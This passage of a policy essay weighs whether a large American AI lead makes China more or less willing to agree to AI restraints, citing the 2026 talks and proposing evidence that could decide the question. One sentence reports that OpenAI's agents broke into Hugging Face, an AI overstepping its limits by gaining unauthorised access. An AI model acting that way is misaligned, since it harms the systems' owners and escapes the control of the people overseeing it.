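The reasoning is that a country far behind has little hope of winning, so it gains more from rules that restrain the leader. The leader can also offer something in return, such as access to its models. But a larger lead makes some agreements less attractive to the country behind. If both countries stopped at their current level, China would stay behind for as long as the agreement lasted, and a larger gap would make that worse. China would sign such an agreement only if it feared an unrestrained American lead more than it disliked staying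 behind.

Werner thinks Beijing might conclude that the United States was shutting it out of a vital technology, and try to disrupt chip production before it fell permanently behind. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* raises a related objection to Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan to negotiate from strength. Aschenbrenner seemed to assume that China wouldn't start a preventive war while the United States built superintelligence, and that Washington could then pressure Beijing into adopting American safety rules without unacceptable consequences.

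The talks of 2026 offer only modest support for Anthropic's claim. China agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel in September even though the American lead was much shorter than in Anthropic's scenario and Kimi K3 had narrowed it on some tests in July. A small lead may have been enough for a small agreement, as Bessent's remark implies. The lead may also have had little to do with it. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer, which gave both governments a reason to want a way to communicate about incidents, whichever country was ahead.

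### Evidence that would separate the two views

The case for a self-fulfilling prophecy would look much stronger if Beijing centralized its compute for a frontier project and internal documents cited American talk of dominance as the reason. A policy change soon after an American speech would also be stronger evidence than one that followed a new chip rule or a startling new model, although these events may come close together.

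If Anthropic's claim is right, China will offer more when it falls further behind and less when it catches up. To test this, researchers would need to compare what each side conceded in successive rounds of talks with the size of the lead at the time. They would need to count only concessions Beijing is reluctant to make, such as letting foreign inspectors into a data center, because it might agree to exchange views regardless of the size of the gap.

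Both views could be partly right, because the United States can hold a lead without boasting about it. Washington could keep its chip controls and stop saying that it seeks global dominance. If Chinese officials then became more willing to discuss limits, that would be good evidence that the language had been an obstacle. If they kept complaining about chips as before, the controls were probably the larger problem.
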